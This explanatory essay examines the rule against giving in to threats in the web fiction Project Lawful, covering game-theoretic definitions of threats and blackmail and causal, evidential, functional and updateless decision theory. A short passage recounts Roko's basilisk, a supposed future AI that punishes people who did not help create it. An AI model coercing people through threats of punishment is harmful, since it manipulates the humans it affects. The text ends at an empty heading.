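# Refusing threats and blackmail in Project Lawful: the rule, its decision theory and its critics

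## What is Project Lawful, and what is its rule about threats?

*Project Lawful*, also called *planecrash*, is a very long work of web fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the pseudonymous writer lintamande. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The story's hero, Keltham, is a young man from dath ilan, an invented civilization that teaches its children that ideal agents never give in to threats. He dies in a plane crash and wakes in a country governed by threats, and much of the plot depends on what he learned in dath ilan. Yudkowsky also holds this view outside the fiction, so readers have debated it as a claim about rational choice as well as a piece of world-building.

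### The work and its format

The story is glowfic, a genre in which two or more people take turns writing fiction as forum posts. Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic Events and Trends* dates the first such thread to September 2012 and the word "glowfic" to July 2014, when a community member coined it for a group of stories whose titles mostly related to light. Each post is shown with the character's name, a small portrait whose expression suits the moment, and the author's username, and some posts consist of only the portrait.

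Yudkowsky, posting as Iarwain, writes Keltham and everything about dath ilan, while lintamande writes the heroine, Carissa Sevar, and most of the world around her. Other authors have smaller parts, according to TV Tropes' *Project Lawful*, a fan-written guide. This division matters to anyone extracting a doctrine from the text, because characters state nearly every doctrine in it, and another author may immediately have a second character misunderstand or exploit what the first one said.

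Yudkowsky's first stories about dath ilan date from 2021. When he announced *Project Lawful* to a wider public in 2022, it had passed a million words and was still growing. The main story is now complete. The first of its threads, *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, has 4,482 posts and is headed *some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*. Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* lists *project lawful and their oblivious boyfriend* and *my fun research project has more existential risk than I anticipated* among the later threads. The pace is slow. In a table of contents that fans made for a read-along podcast, the opening "book" takes 25,292 words to get Keltham from his arrival to his first journey by teleportation.

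### Dath ilan and Golarion

Yudkowsky designed dath ilan as a world in which he would be the average person. It has a world government, land-value taxes and an annual festival at which citizens practise overthrowing the government. The essay *review planecrash* describes another practice relevant to the rule about threats. Dath ilan pays very large rewards to anyone who designs a curriculum that lowers the age at which an average child learns the mathematics of cooperation. Adults there therefore treat bargaining theory as basic knowledge, as other people treat arithmetic. In his first conversation with Carissa, Keltham remarks that her people lack "explicit math about inexploitable equilibria", meaning roughly a theory of situations in which nobody leaves an easy gain for someone else to take. He infers from this that they must be missing a great deal else.

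Keltham is selfish by the standards of his home, and he means to get rich. He lands in Golarion, a world of magic and active gods that the games company Paizo created for the role-playing game Pathfinder. According to Glowfic Wiki's *Golarion*, lintamande and another writer, apprenticebard, have heavily reworked the setting. When people in Golarion die, the goddess Pharasma and her judges send each soul to one of nine afterlives. One of these is Hell, which belongs to the god Asmodeus. His devils torture the souls that arrive and, after centuries, turn some of them into devils.

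Asmodeus also has a country on the surface, Cheliax, a tyranny that reads its subjects' minds for heresy. Carissa is a wizard in its army. She expects to go to Hell and hopes to be promoted to devil; she thinks eternal torture is plainly better than ceasing to exist. Her superiors see how valuable Keltham's knowledge is, so they surround him with her and a class of students to draw it out, while hiding from him what Cheliax does to people. He gives most of his lectures, which range from probability theory to the periodic table, while being deceived in this way. In the thread *happy days increasing the universe-conquering capabilities of Lawful Evil*, he explains combustion to a class that looks "thrilled and terrified". After he makes a joke, one student magically messages another to ask whether the harmless person she is pretending to be would say she wishes he wouldn't joke like that, and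 is told no. Keltham has occasional suspicions but does not find out the truth until the end of the sixth thread. What he then plans to do about Hell, and to Pharasma's whole Creation if necessary, is the hardest application of the rule about threats.

### The shoes and the broken arm

The rule enters the story through a question about schools. Chelish teachers punish pupils who do badly, and Keltham cannot see why anyone would. His students think this is normal. In the first thread one of them, Pilar, assures him that if they want a whipping to help a lesson sink in, they can arrange it outside class. Keltham's puzzlement leads him to a parable in which somebody threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes. He says you should fight, even though a broken arm is worse than losing your shoes.

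Keltham concedes that a broken arm is worse than losing a pair of shoes, and he does not claim that the robber is probably bluffing. Anyone who compares only those two outcomes will give up the shoes, but Keltham thinks this is the wrong way to decide. The general dath ilani rule is that an ideal agent does not give in when someone sets up a harm just to make it give in, however large the harm. In an extreme version that readers attribute to Yudkowsky, dath ilan would see the universe destroyed rather than pay five dollars to aliens who threatened to destroy it. The rule does not cover ordinary trade, in which Keltham bargains as hard as anyone in the book and charges Cheliax heavily for each invention he brings.

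The parable is a rather weak argument about schools, because a teacher who whips a pupil for yesterday's mistakes is trying to train the pupil, and training by punishment need not involve a threat. In a side thread, the Chelish queen Abrogail complains that her subjects are bad at torture. As TV Tropes reports the scene, she observes that mortals who hurt people explain it by what has already happened, whereas devils explain it by what they want to happen next. She thinks pain changes conduct only if the victim can see which actions lead to more of it and which to less. By that standard, much Chelish punishment would not even work as a threat. The robber comes closer to meeting it, because he states his demand in advance.

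One early reader at first took the scene as a joke about Keltham's upbringing. Dath ilan had gone to great lengths to make refusal pay, and he had failed to notice that he no longer lived there. Much further into the story, the same reader reported that refusing threats was a considered philosophical position and important to the plot, though the text had still not fully explained it. By then the authors had reserved a separate thread for the explanation and promised to write it "eventually", but they appear never to have done so. Readers who wanted an exact statement have had to assemble one from remarks scattered through the story, which is one reason they disagree about what the rule says.

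### Payoffs, policies and two theories of choice

Keltham is rejecting the following calculation. A payoff is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for somebody, and the expected value of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that losing the shoes is worth −10 to the target and a broken arm −100. The better choice then depends entirely on how likely the robber is to carry out his threat. If he would do so half the time, refusal has an expected value of −50, and surrender, at −10, is better. Refusal is better only if the chance of a broken arm is below one in ten.

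The calculation changes if one evaluates a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does in every situation it might meet. Suppose a man who always surrenders attracts thirty robbers in his lifetime, because word gets round, while a man who always fights attracts only two, who misjudge him and each break his arm. The first man loses 300 and the second 200. The figures are invented, but they show how an act that looks foolish by itself can belong to a policy that does well. The result depends on robbers being able to tell the two men apart. If they can't, they rob both men equally often, and the fighter loses more.

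Philosophers have two standard theories of how to choose a single act. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best causal consequences. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. The two usually agree, but they differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause.

A traveller packing for a mountain road can bring a spare pair of old shoes to hand over to a robber. The robber decided last night whether to wait at the pass. He never sees anybody's luggage, but he is a good judge of character, and he waits for nine in ten of the travellers who pack old shoes and one in ten of those who don't. If he is there, a traveller with old shoes loses 10 by handing them over, and one without them loses good boots worth 30. If he is not there, nobody loses anything. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the traveller should pack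 the old shoes, because packing can't change the robber's decision and the spare pair either saves 20 or makes no difference. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the traveller should leave them at home, because the expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 with them and 0.1 × 30 = 3 without them.

Suppose the robber steps into the road and threatens to break the traveller's arm. He is certain to do it if the traveller refuses, and the two will never meet again. CDT and EDT again both imply that the traveller should hand over the footwear. Under CDT, this is because a broken arm is the larger loss. Under EDT, refusing can no longer be good news about whether the robber will come, because the traveller can already see him. Keltham's advice to fight follows from neither theory. It requires one by which the traveller still judges his policy after the threat has arrived, such as functional decision theory,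 which Yudkowsky has helped develop.

### Credible threats and the ultimatum game

The robber also has a choice. Suppose the shoes are worth 10 to him, and he counts the effort and risk of breaking an arm as a loss of 5. If the target refuses, he can break the arm and end up at −5, or walk away with 0. A robber who considers only the consequences from that point on will walk away. Game theorists call a threat credible if carrying it out would be the threatener's best move once the target has refused, so this threat is not credible. If a reputation for breaking arms were worth 20 to him in later robberies, breaking the arm would gain him 15, and the threat would be credible. He could also bind himself beforehand to break the arm of anyone who refuses. Without the benefit to his reputation, a robber who does this gains on average only if more than one target in three gives in, since he gains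 10 when a target gives in and loses 5 when one refuses.

In Baseline, the language of dath ilan, the word that the story translates as "threat" suggests that the threat is not credible. Dath ilani's own approach to bargaining also relies on non-credible threats, so they are not simply calling bluffs.

The standard model for this is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Dath ilani children play a version with sweets called jellychips. Two children solve a puzzle machine together, then one sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 12 to divide the jellychips. The other may then press a button to make the machine pay out those shares. Suppose the first child keeps 11 and offers 1. A second child who compares 1 with 0 presses the button, and a first child who foresees this has no reason to offer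 more. The second child could announce beforehand that she will refuse anything under 6. If the first believes her, he does best to offer 6, because a greedier split will leave him with nothing. But if he does offer less, she loses whatever she would have received by refusing it, just as the robber loses 5 by breaking an arm.

The child's refusal and the robber's violence look alike when judged by payoffs from that moment on. Each of them announces an act that hurts both parties in order to change what the other will do. Dath ilan approves of the child and tells the robber's victim to fight, so its rule cannot forbid every announcement of this kind.

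## What counts as a threat?

Readers have drawn a test from the story for telling threats from warnings, based on whether the speaker would still benefit from imposing a penalty if the people who might suffer it never changed their behaviour. If so, announcing it is a warning, because the speaker would impose it anyway. It is a threat if the speaker benefits only when fear of the penalty makes somebody act differently. Dath ilan's ideal agents refuse threats, so they have no reason to threaten one another.

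### Exile and crucifixion

Dath ilan exiles people who kill. Exile protects everyone else by keeping the killer away from them, even if it doesn't reform him or deter other killers. Governments in Golarion crucify people who don't pay their taxes. A crucifixion uses up materials and kills a potential taxpayer, and it raises money only if it frightens other people into paying.

Suppose that twenty households in a village each refuse to pay a tax of 10, and that crucifying one householder costs the ruler 3. If the other nineteen then pay, he collects 190, for a net gain of 187. If they keep refusing, he collects nothing and loses 3 with each crucifixion, however many he carries out.

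A law may still deter people as a side effect. Some people in dath ilan presumably refrain from killing because they do not want to be exiled, but the law passes the test because safety alone justifies exile. If the government made the place of exile wretched to frighten people more, the added misery would fail the test, though exile itself would still pass.

Dath ilani keep threats out of their laws partly because they find them distasteful and partly because they think it "foolish and dangerous" to build a civilization that would stop working if its people became more rational. If the villagers in the example became rational enough to refuse threats, their ruler would have no revenue and his state would fail. Dath ilan's government must therefore offer people reasons to cooperate that still hold when everyone refuses threats.

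Keltham describes those reasons in a lecture on government. As a small boy he believed that objects just belonged to people, until a teacher asked him to imagine that one woman, Elzbeth, had acquired all the land in the world through voluntary trades. Children born afterwards would own nothing and would have no reason to respect her claim to the land. Dath ilan therefore treats landholders as renting unimproved land from everybody, at a price set by competitive bidding, and spends the rent on public services. A landholder who stopped paying would presumably lose the lease to the next bidder, which, unlike a crucifixion, would bring in money even if it frightened no one.

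The citizens' power over their government works similarly. Dath ilani estimate that overthrowing it would cost about 5% of a year's output, or twenty days' income for everyone. If bad government costs them more than that, replacing it is worthwhile in itself, and telling the government so is a warning. If bad government costs them less, vowing to overthrow it would be a threat. Rehearsing a revolution every year lowers the cost of a real one, so smaller abuses give people a real reason to act.

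Punishing theft is a less clear case. A dath ilani whose shirt is stolen may spend more than the shirt is worth on finding the thief, reasoning that it does less damage if the first victim starts the hunt than if the tenth does. The hunt passes the test if it leaves the thief unable to steal again, because it protects the next nine victims from a man who might never reform. If its purpose is to scare other thieves, it resembles the crucifixion on a smaller scale. Most real punishments do some of each, so the test can't always give a single answer.

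### The textbook definition

Game theorists define a threat by its payoffs. In Philip Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy* (1993), Alice threatens Bob when she announces that if he does a certain thing, she will respond in a way that harms them both. The threat should work if Bob believes her and the harm to him is larger than his gain from going ahead. Her response must harm her too, because if it benefited her, Bob would expect it anyway and she would only be warning him. The economist Thomas Schelling had already made this distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where a threatener commits to doing something it would prefer not to do if the occasion arose.

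A promise also commits the speaker to a loss, but it helps the listener. For example, Alice promises Bob that if he does as she asks, she will do something that is good for him and bad for her. If hurting Bob would benefit her, she cannot threaten him with it in this sense, but she can promise not to do it. Keeping a promise and carrying out a threat both leave the speaker worse off at the time, so people need something to hold them to their word. Gratitude and anger may have evolved partly for that purpose.

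The textbook definition and the story's test agree about the village, where each crucifixion costs the ruler 3, and about exile, which benefits the people who impose it. They disagree about the child who turns down one jellychip out of twelve. If she refuses, she loses 1 and the other child loses 11, so her vow to refuse is a threat by the textbook definition. So is the announcement "I never give in to threats", since the speaker commits to suffering a broken arm rather than letting a robber profit. Dath ilan approves of both. One reader exaggerated in concluding that the story's meaning of "threat" was almost the opposite of the textbook's, but the difference is large enough to mislead anyone who assumes Keltham is using the standard term.

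A robber whose reputation for breaking arms earns him more than the violence costs is giving a warning by the textbook definition, but making a threat by the story's test. The extra income comes entirely from later victims who hand over their shoes. If nobody ever gave in, his reputation would be worth nothing and he would have no reason to break arms.

A robber might even train himself to enjoy breaking arms. He would then benefit from the violence, so the textbook definition would again class his announcement as a warning. This report's working definition of a threat is a conditional harm that the threatener would have no reason to set up unless it expected the target to change its behaviour. By that definition, the announcement is still a threat if he acquired the taste in order to rob people. I think this is right, but it is hard to apply, because the victim would have to know the robber's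 history to tell whether he had trained himself to enjoy violence or had always enjoyed it. He would behave the same way on the road in either case.

### A robber, a lender, a buyer and a blackmailer

An armed robber breaks into a house and tells the owner she will shoot him unless he hands over his valuables. Suppose the neighbours would hear a shot, and the police hunt murderers much harder than burglars. If the owner were deaf, she would rather leave than kill him. She works herself into a rage only because she thinks he can hear her, so this is a threat under both definitions. He would have been better off if she had believed he was deaf.

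Suppose instead that she shoots anyone who gets in her way, because a dead man can't identify her. She would shoot a deaf owner too, so her words are a warning, and a useful one to an owner who can hear them. They may still not persuade him to cooperate, since he could identify her just as well after handing over his valuables. She would also have to promise to spare him, and he has little reason to trust a promise from someone who has just shown that she is willing to kill.

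A lender who repossesses a house usually gains by it. If the house will sell for 80,000 and eviction costs 10,000, the lender recovers 70,000 whether or not the prospect of repossession frightens the borrower or anyone else into paying. The repossession notice is therefore a warning by both definitions. But suppose the borrower had pledged his grandmother's letters, which nobody would buy. The lender would gain nothing by burning them, so a clause that says they will be burned if he defaults is a threat. The borrower may still have suggested the clause himself, because nobody would lend to him without some security. If he were known to ignore threats, the pledge would be useless to both of them, and he would get the loan only if the lender trusted him to repay anyway. A conditional harm can therefore be a threat by either definition and still be part of a bargain that both sides wanted.

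The same words from a buyer can be a warning or a threat. Suppose a company tells its supplier that it will leave unless prices fall by 5% within a month. If a rival has already offered the lower price, the company gains by leaving, and its statement is a warning that is useful to the supplier. If there is no rival and the company would suffer from leaving, it is making a threat. The supplier may be unable to tell which is true, and if it is known to refuse threats, the company has a reason to invent a rival.

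A shopper might similarly spend $6 on travel to save $5 at a distant shop, hoping to make the nearer one lower its prices. She loses $1 on the trip, so her policy is a threat by the textbook definition. It is also a threat by the story's test if the hope of lower prices is her only reason for going. But if the nearer shop is overcharging, she is in much the same position as the child refusing one jellychip. If its prices reflect the real cost of doing business there, she may help bankrupt it and then have to make the longer trip every time.

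A blackmailer who wants 1,000 to destroy some embarrassing photographs is usually making a threat by both definitions. Publishing them would take effort, might lead to prosecution and would earn him nothing. If a newspaper offers to hold back the same photographs for a fee, it is making a promise in the textbook sense, because it would lose sales by not printing them. Most people would call this blackmail too, and the working definition can explain why in some cases. If the newspaper paid a photographer to follow the man in them because he looked likely to pay, it set up the harm in order to collect the fee. If it got the photographs by accident and would otherwise print them, its offer is not a threat by either definition.

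### Harm relative to what?

Each of these judgements compares the harm with some baseline, and people can disagree about the baseline. Suppose a blackmailer has put a bomb under a man's car, which is worth 8,000, and wants 1,000 to remove it. A stranded driver has a similar car, which has broken down and will be scrap unless a mechanic repairs it for 1,000. Each owner must choose between losing 1,000 and losing 8,000. Most people would say that only the driver is being offered a trade, because he would have lost his car if the mechanic had done nothing, whereas the blackmailed man would have kept both his car and his money if the blackmailer had done nothing.

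Blackmail and trade can be defined by comparing the target's options with the default. In blackmail, both options are worse for the target than the default, and one is better for the blackmailer. In trade, at least one option is better for the target than the default. But once the bomb is in place, the default can no longer happen. Someone who looks only at the available outcomes will see the same choice in both cases, and might regard removing the bomb as a service worth paying for. The target needs a reason to give weight to the default even though it is now impossible, and a way to work out what it would have been.

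The simplest default is that the other party does nothing. This works for most dealings between strangers, since doing nothing takes little effort and most people have nothing to do with each other. It works badly for a bystander who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. If he does nothing, the child drowns, so this default counts his demand as a trade. Many people would call it extortion, because they think he ought to save the child for free.

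Another possible default is what the other party would have done if it had thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. On this view, a kind bystander who demands money to rescue the child is making a threat, because he would have rescued the child for free, while a callous one is offering a trade, because he would have walked past. This seems to reflect a real difference between the two men, but it also means that a rule against paying threateners would reward people for being or becoming callous. It is also hard to say what a person who can't respond to incentives would be like, and the other party's behaviour might depend on the details.

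Another possible test is whether the target is worse off after hearing from the other party than it had expected to be, but this can give the wrong answer because it depends on the target's expectations. A shopkeeper who pays protection money every week would be pleasantly surprised by a smaller demand, but the gang would still be threatening him. A supplier may be dismayed to learn that a customer has found a cheaper rival, though the customer is only giving a warning.

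Customary duties seem to explain the drowning child better, since people generally agree that the bystander should help. But such duties don't settle disputes in which each side thinks the other has failed in its duty. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public over money, and each accusation is reasonable given the accuser's baseline.

The story's test also gives awkward results for some commercial practices. In the nineteenth century, railway companies put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages to make passengers buy second-class tickets. Some software companies disable features that already work and charge customers to turn them back on. The railway company profits from the discomfort only if passengers change their behaviour, so by the test it is a threat. But a hard bench is better than no train, and a passenger who refused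 to ride on principle would only lose a cheap journey. People resent these practices, perhaps because they compare the bench with the decent one the company could have provided for the same money.

It may be possible to do without a default by asking which encounters the target wants more of. A car owner wants mechanics to seek him out and blackmailers to pick someone else. If he becomes known for refusing, both will go elsewhere, which helps him with blackmailers but hurts him with mechanics. This test is attractive because it depends only on the effects of his policy. But it makes "threat" little more than a name for the demands that are best refused, so someone unsure whether to refuse couldn't decide by asking whether he faced a threat.

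The sceptic who raised the problem of the default suspected that this was true of the ordinary concept too. On this view, people's minds conclude, by some process they can't inspect, that they should not cooperate, and they experience that conclusion as the feeling of being blackmailed. Anyone following "Don't give in to blackmail" would then have to rely mostly on intuition. I think this is partly right. The slogan is still useful when people's intuitions agree, as they do about the bomb, but it gives them no way to resolve a disagreement.

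### The vow to refuse less than five dollars

In July 2026, a reader raised a difficulty for dath ilan's approach to bargaining. Two players have $10 to divide in an ultimatum game. The proposer plans to keep $9 and offer $1 because she wants more money, not because she wants to hurt the responder. The responder then announces that he will refuse anything under $5. Refusing $1 would cost him $1 and her $9, and his only reason for announcing this is to change her offer. By the story's test, he seems to be threatening her. If she never gives in to threats, she should offer $1 anyway. He will then refuse, and both will get nothing even though they followed dath ilani teaching.

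The usual reply is that the responder is only asking for a fair share. He may vow to refuse less than $5, but a vow to refuse less than $9 would be a threat. This probably works in dath ilan, where people learn the same theory of fairness as children. Elsewhere, the proposer may believe that she deserves more because she is hungrier, or because she needs $8 to pay off a dangerous debt. They can't settle the argument just by comparing payoff numbers. If Bob's preferences for apples are rewritten so that each apple counts as 2 units instead of 1, he will make the same choices, but a split that gave him and Alice equal units will no longer be equal. A fixed limit also leaves no room for error. If the fair share were really $4.99, a vow to refuse anything under $5 would be a threat. Dath ilani reduce this problem by refusing slightly unfair offers only some of the time, but they still need to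 know what is fair.

A more general version of the reply treats each player's policy as an offer to the other. The policy is acceptable if the response that is best for the other player would also give the best result for the two of them together. The best response to "nothing under $5" is to offer $5, and the best response to "nothing under $9" is to offer $9. In both cases the players receive all $10 between them, so one can object to the second policy only with a standard for how the money should be divided. The definition of a threat then depends on that standard, and standards differ a great deal. If fairness depends on bargaining power, a person with nothing to offer or withhold is owed nothing, and taking his property might count as fair, but he is owed as much as anyone else if fairness ignores bargaining power.

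Another reply compares the outcome with a default in which the two players never met. If the responder refuses, both end up with $0, as they would have by default. The proposer has not lost $9, because it was never hers. But a robber who breaks somebody's arm leaves him worse off than if they had never met. I find this the most convincing answer for the ultimatum game as people normally describe it.

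What counts as a threat depends on facts outside the payoffs, however. Suppose the proposer already owns the $10 and the responder has a match. She offers him $1 out of politeness, and he vows to burn all the money unless she gives him $5. The possible results are the same as before: she gets $9 and he gets $1, they get $5 each, or they both get nothing. But he is plainly an extortionist, because she owned the money beforehand, and a table of payoffs does not show that. One could add ownership to the model, but in Keltham's lecture ownership is a convention that people have reason to respect only if it gives them a fair share. So in dath ilan, at least, the default depends on fairness again.

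Some readers think a threat is a consequence that the wider culture considers illegitimate. By this definition, a man who says he will hit you unless you give him money is making a threat, but a householder who says she will call the police on burglars is not. This fits ordinary speech and explains why people who obey the law to avoid arrest don't seem to be giving in to blackmail. But Chelish culture approves of whipping schoolchildren, and governments in Golarion openly crucify tax evaders, so if local approval were enough, neither punishment would count as a threat. Supporters could count only consequences that improve society as legitimate, but they would then need a theory of which ones do.

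One could also accept that the responder is making a threat and argue that some threats are good. If a proposer would give $8 to someone who threatened to refuse less, and $2 to anyone else, making the threat gets the responder $6 more. A proposer who faces such a threat might do better by giving in occasionally than by never giving in. This view keeps the textbook definition and needs no exception for the responder, but it gives up the claim that ideal agents never yield to threats. Its supporters would still have to say which threats to resist, and dath ilani would presumably say those that demand more than a fair share.

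Purely formal definitions have not avoided the problem. One proposal starts with a game that has a single equilibrium, meaning a single pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. One player then makes a credible threat before play begins. If this leaves the threatener better off and the other player worse off than in the equilibrium, the threatener has been "too pushy". In the ultimatum game, the natural starting point is the outcome that CDT predicts, in which the proposer offers as little as possible and the responder accepts. The vow to refuse less than $5 makes the responder better off and the proposer worse off, so by this definition the responder is too pushy, and so are dath ilani children. Many games also have several equilibria, and the proposal doesn't specify which one to use.

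No formal definition of a threat is generally accepted. The Baseline word translated as "threat" is supposed to have an exact mathematical meaning, but Project Lawful never gives the mathematics, and some readers doubt that anyone could. The working definition is still good enough for the cases of the robber and the crucified taxpayer, because hardly anyone disputes what each victim would have had without the threat. It helps much less when two business partners each believe the other is demanding too much, since either could sincerely call the other's refusal to sign a threat.

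## Why would refusing a threat be rational?

Neither causal nor evidential decision theory supports Keltham's advice to refuse a robber who is certain to carry out his threat and will never return. Defending that advice requires a theory in which refusing can benefit the victim by making the threat less likely to have been made. Such a theory took more than fifty years to develop, and most of the academic philosophers who have commented on it think it is wrong.

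### From Schelling to functional decision theory

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its own freedom. A shopkeeper who can't open his safe, and has a sign on the door saying so, is a poor target for robbers. But this protects him only because he can't open it, and a shopkeeper who knows the combination still has every reason to use it when somebody points a gun at him.

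Derek Parfit took up this difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people share an island. One of them always carries out his threats, and he has a bomb that would kill them both, so he can make the other work as his slave. The slave can free himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", if the bomber can see that he has changed. Parfit agreed that it would be rational to become one. But if the bomber then absent-mindedly made another threat, Parfit thought it would be irrational for the slave to ignore it and be blown up, even though he had good reason to acquire the disposition that makes him ignore it.

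For much of the 1980s, David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994) he defended a weaker view, that an agent should stick to a plan only if doing so will leave the agent better off than never having adopted it. Someone who keeps a promise to repay a favour passes this test, because he would not have received the favour without the promise. The threat-ignorer who is about to die seems to fail it, since he would have been better off as a slave.

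Others returned to the problem on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky founded. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed an "updateless" agent, which chooses the best single plan to cover every observation it might make and does not revise the plan's value after making one. In 2010 Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of an abstract computation. Anyone else who runs or predicts the same computation will get the same output.

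That summer, a LessWrong user called Roko applied these ideas to an imagined threat. He suggested that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it, and that fear of this punishment might make some of them help now. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped make the idea famous as "Roko's basilisk". He later said that he had never believed the argument.

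Timeless decision theory gives its followers a reason to refuse blackmail from the future, although some people took the episode to mean that the theory leaves them open to it. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, so it gains nothing by punishing them. It could benefit only from a policy of punishment that people foresaw and gave in to. If they would refuse anyway, it has no reason to adopt the policy. It is also doubtful that anyone alive in 2010 could predict such an AI well enough for its policy to influence them.

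Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later put these ideas into a more standard form. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a single rule under which an agent resists blackmail without having to commit itself beforehand. A related paper on the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

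### Functional decision theory

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in the agent's beliefs, goals and latest observation and returns an act. The agent picks the output that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account the effects of that choice everywhere somebody runs or predicts the function.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on it. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down a calculator's result would have written something different if the result had been different. But if two calculators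 both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because if the owner of one had bought a green one instead, the other would still be pink.

A blackmailer who understands her target well is roughly in the position of the other calculator. She predicts what he will do by going through something like his reasoning. So when he imagines deciding differently, he should also imagine that she predicted that different decision.

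In causal, evidential and functional decision theory, the agent imagines taking each available act, works out the expected value of what would follow, and picks the best act. The theories differ in what else the agent imagines changing along with the act. In the table, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, a is an act, and "do" means changing one thing together with whatever depends on it.

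| Theory | Quantity to maximize | What changes along with the act |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Expected V, given x and a | Everything the act is evidence about |
| CDT | Expected V, given x and do(act = a) | Only what the act causes |
| FDT | Expected V, given do(FDT(x) = a) | Whatever depends on the function's output, including good predictions of it |

Under FDT, the observation x identifies which output the agent is choosing. In the other two theories, x is a settled fact, and the agent considers only situations in which it holds. Under FDT, a target who has received a blackmail letter asks what would happen if his function returned "refuse" when given such a letter, and one possible answer is that nobody would have sent it.

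FDT does not treat every correlation this way. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the simplest form of EDT, a smoker should quit, because continuing would be evidence that he has the lesion. Under FDT he should keep smoking, because whether he gets cancer does not depend on a prediction of his choice. The robber at the mountain pass, who judges travellers by their character, is more like a predictor than a lesion. If his judgement reflects how they reason about packing, an FDT traveller leaves the old shoes at home.

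### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Dai's proposal, reaches the same answers about blackmail more directly. The agent calculates how well each possible policy would do on average, using the probabilities it held before observing anything, and follows the best one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) cites a definition by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, under which the agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to do.

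Under UDT, an agent can respond to anything it learns. MacAskill (2019), however, objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but now knows he prefers hummus would have to keep ordering avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by the earlier probabilities is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like, so the agent orders hummus. Unlike an ordinary agent, a UDT agent also gives weight to situations that could have arisen but did not, because its policy affects what happens in those too.

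Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses policies, but most of their examples use the simpler version, which chooses single acts. Demski describes FDT as an umbrella term for this family of theories and UDT as the clearer illustration. "Best by the prior probabilities" has an exact meaning for a single agent whose situation can be drawn as a tree of chances and choices. Its meaning is much less clear when several such agents are predicting one another, or when an agent is uncertain about mathematics.

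### Mechanical Blackmail

The main example of a threat in *Functional Decision Theory* comes from an earlier paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She writes a program that will publish it unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts him perfectly and runs the program only if she expects him to pay. He then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

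The program makes the threat credible because she cannot change her mind later. The threat also fits the working definition, since she would have no reason to endanger herself if she did not expect him to pay.

CDT and EDT both imply that the target should give in, as with the robber who has already stepped into the road. The program is running, nothing the target does now can alter the blackmailer's earlier prediction, and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can follow the same reasoning, so she knows she can safely blackmail people who use either theory. Such people would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

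An FDT target compares two possible outputs of his function for the input "letter". If it returns "pay", the blackmailer will have predicted this and run the program, and he loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", she will have predicted that and left him alone, so he loses nothing. He therefore refuses, and because she predicts him perfectly, he never gets a letter.

She made her prediction by working out what his function returns, and he is now working out the same thing, so he does not need to affect the past. However, he judges refusal by imagining a world in which he has nothing to refuse, even if he is holding a letter.

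### XOR Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein also devised XOR Blackmail, named after "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner hears a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how he would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter if the house has no termites and he would pay, or if it has termites and he would refuse. The letter truthfully explains all this.

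| Owner's policy | House is sound | House is infested |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes; loses $1,000 | No letter; loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter; loses nothing | Letter comes; loses $1,000,000 |

The policies differ in cost only when the house has no termites, and then the payer loses $1,000 for nothing. If the chance of termites is 1%, refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $10,990.

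An EDT owner still pays. Once the letter has arrived, paying would mean the house has no termites and refusing would mean it has them, so paying is much better news. He pays even if he knows exactly how he makes decisions, and the predictor can collect $1,000 from him whenever he doesn't have termites.

Homeowners who follow CDT or FDT both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. The CDT owner reasons that paying won't get rid of termites. If asked what would have happened had he paid, he says he would still have received the letter and still have had termites, which implies that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT owner says the letter would not have come. His policy affects whether he receives the letter, but not whether his house has termites.

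Despite the name, the letter is not a threat by the working definition. The predictor doesn't cause the termites, and she won't do anything to the owner if he refuses. Her letter is only news of a harm that already exists, so CDT is enough to protect the owner. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, the blackmailer decides whether to create the danger based on what she expects her target to do, and a CDT target does not take that into account.

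### How good must the blackmailer's prediction be?

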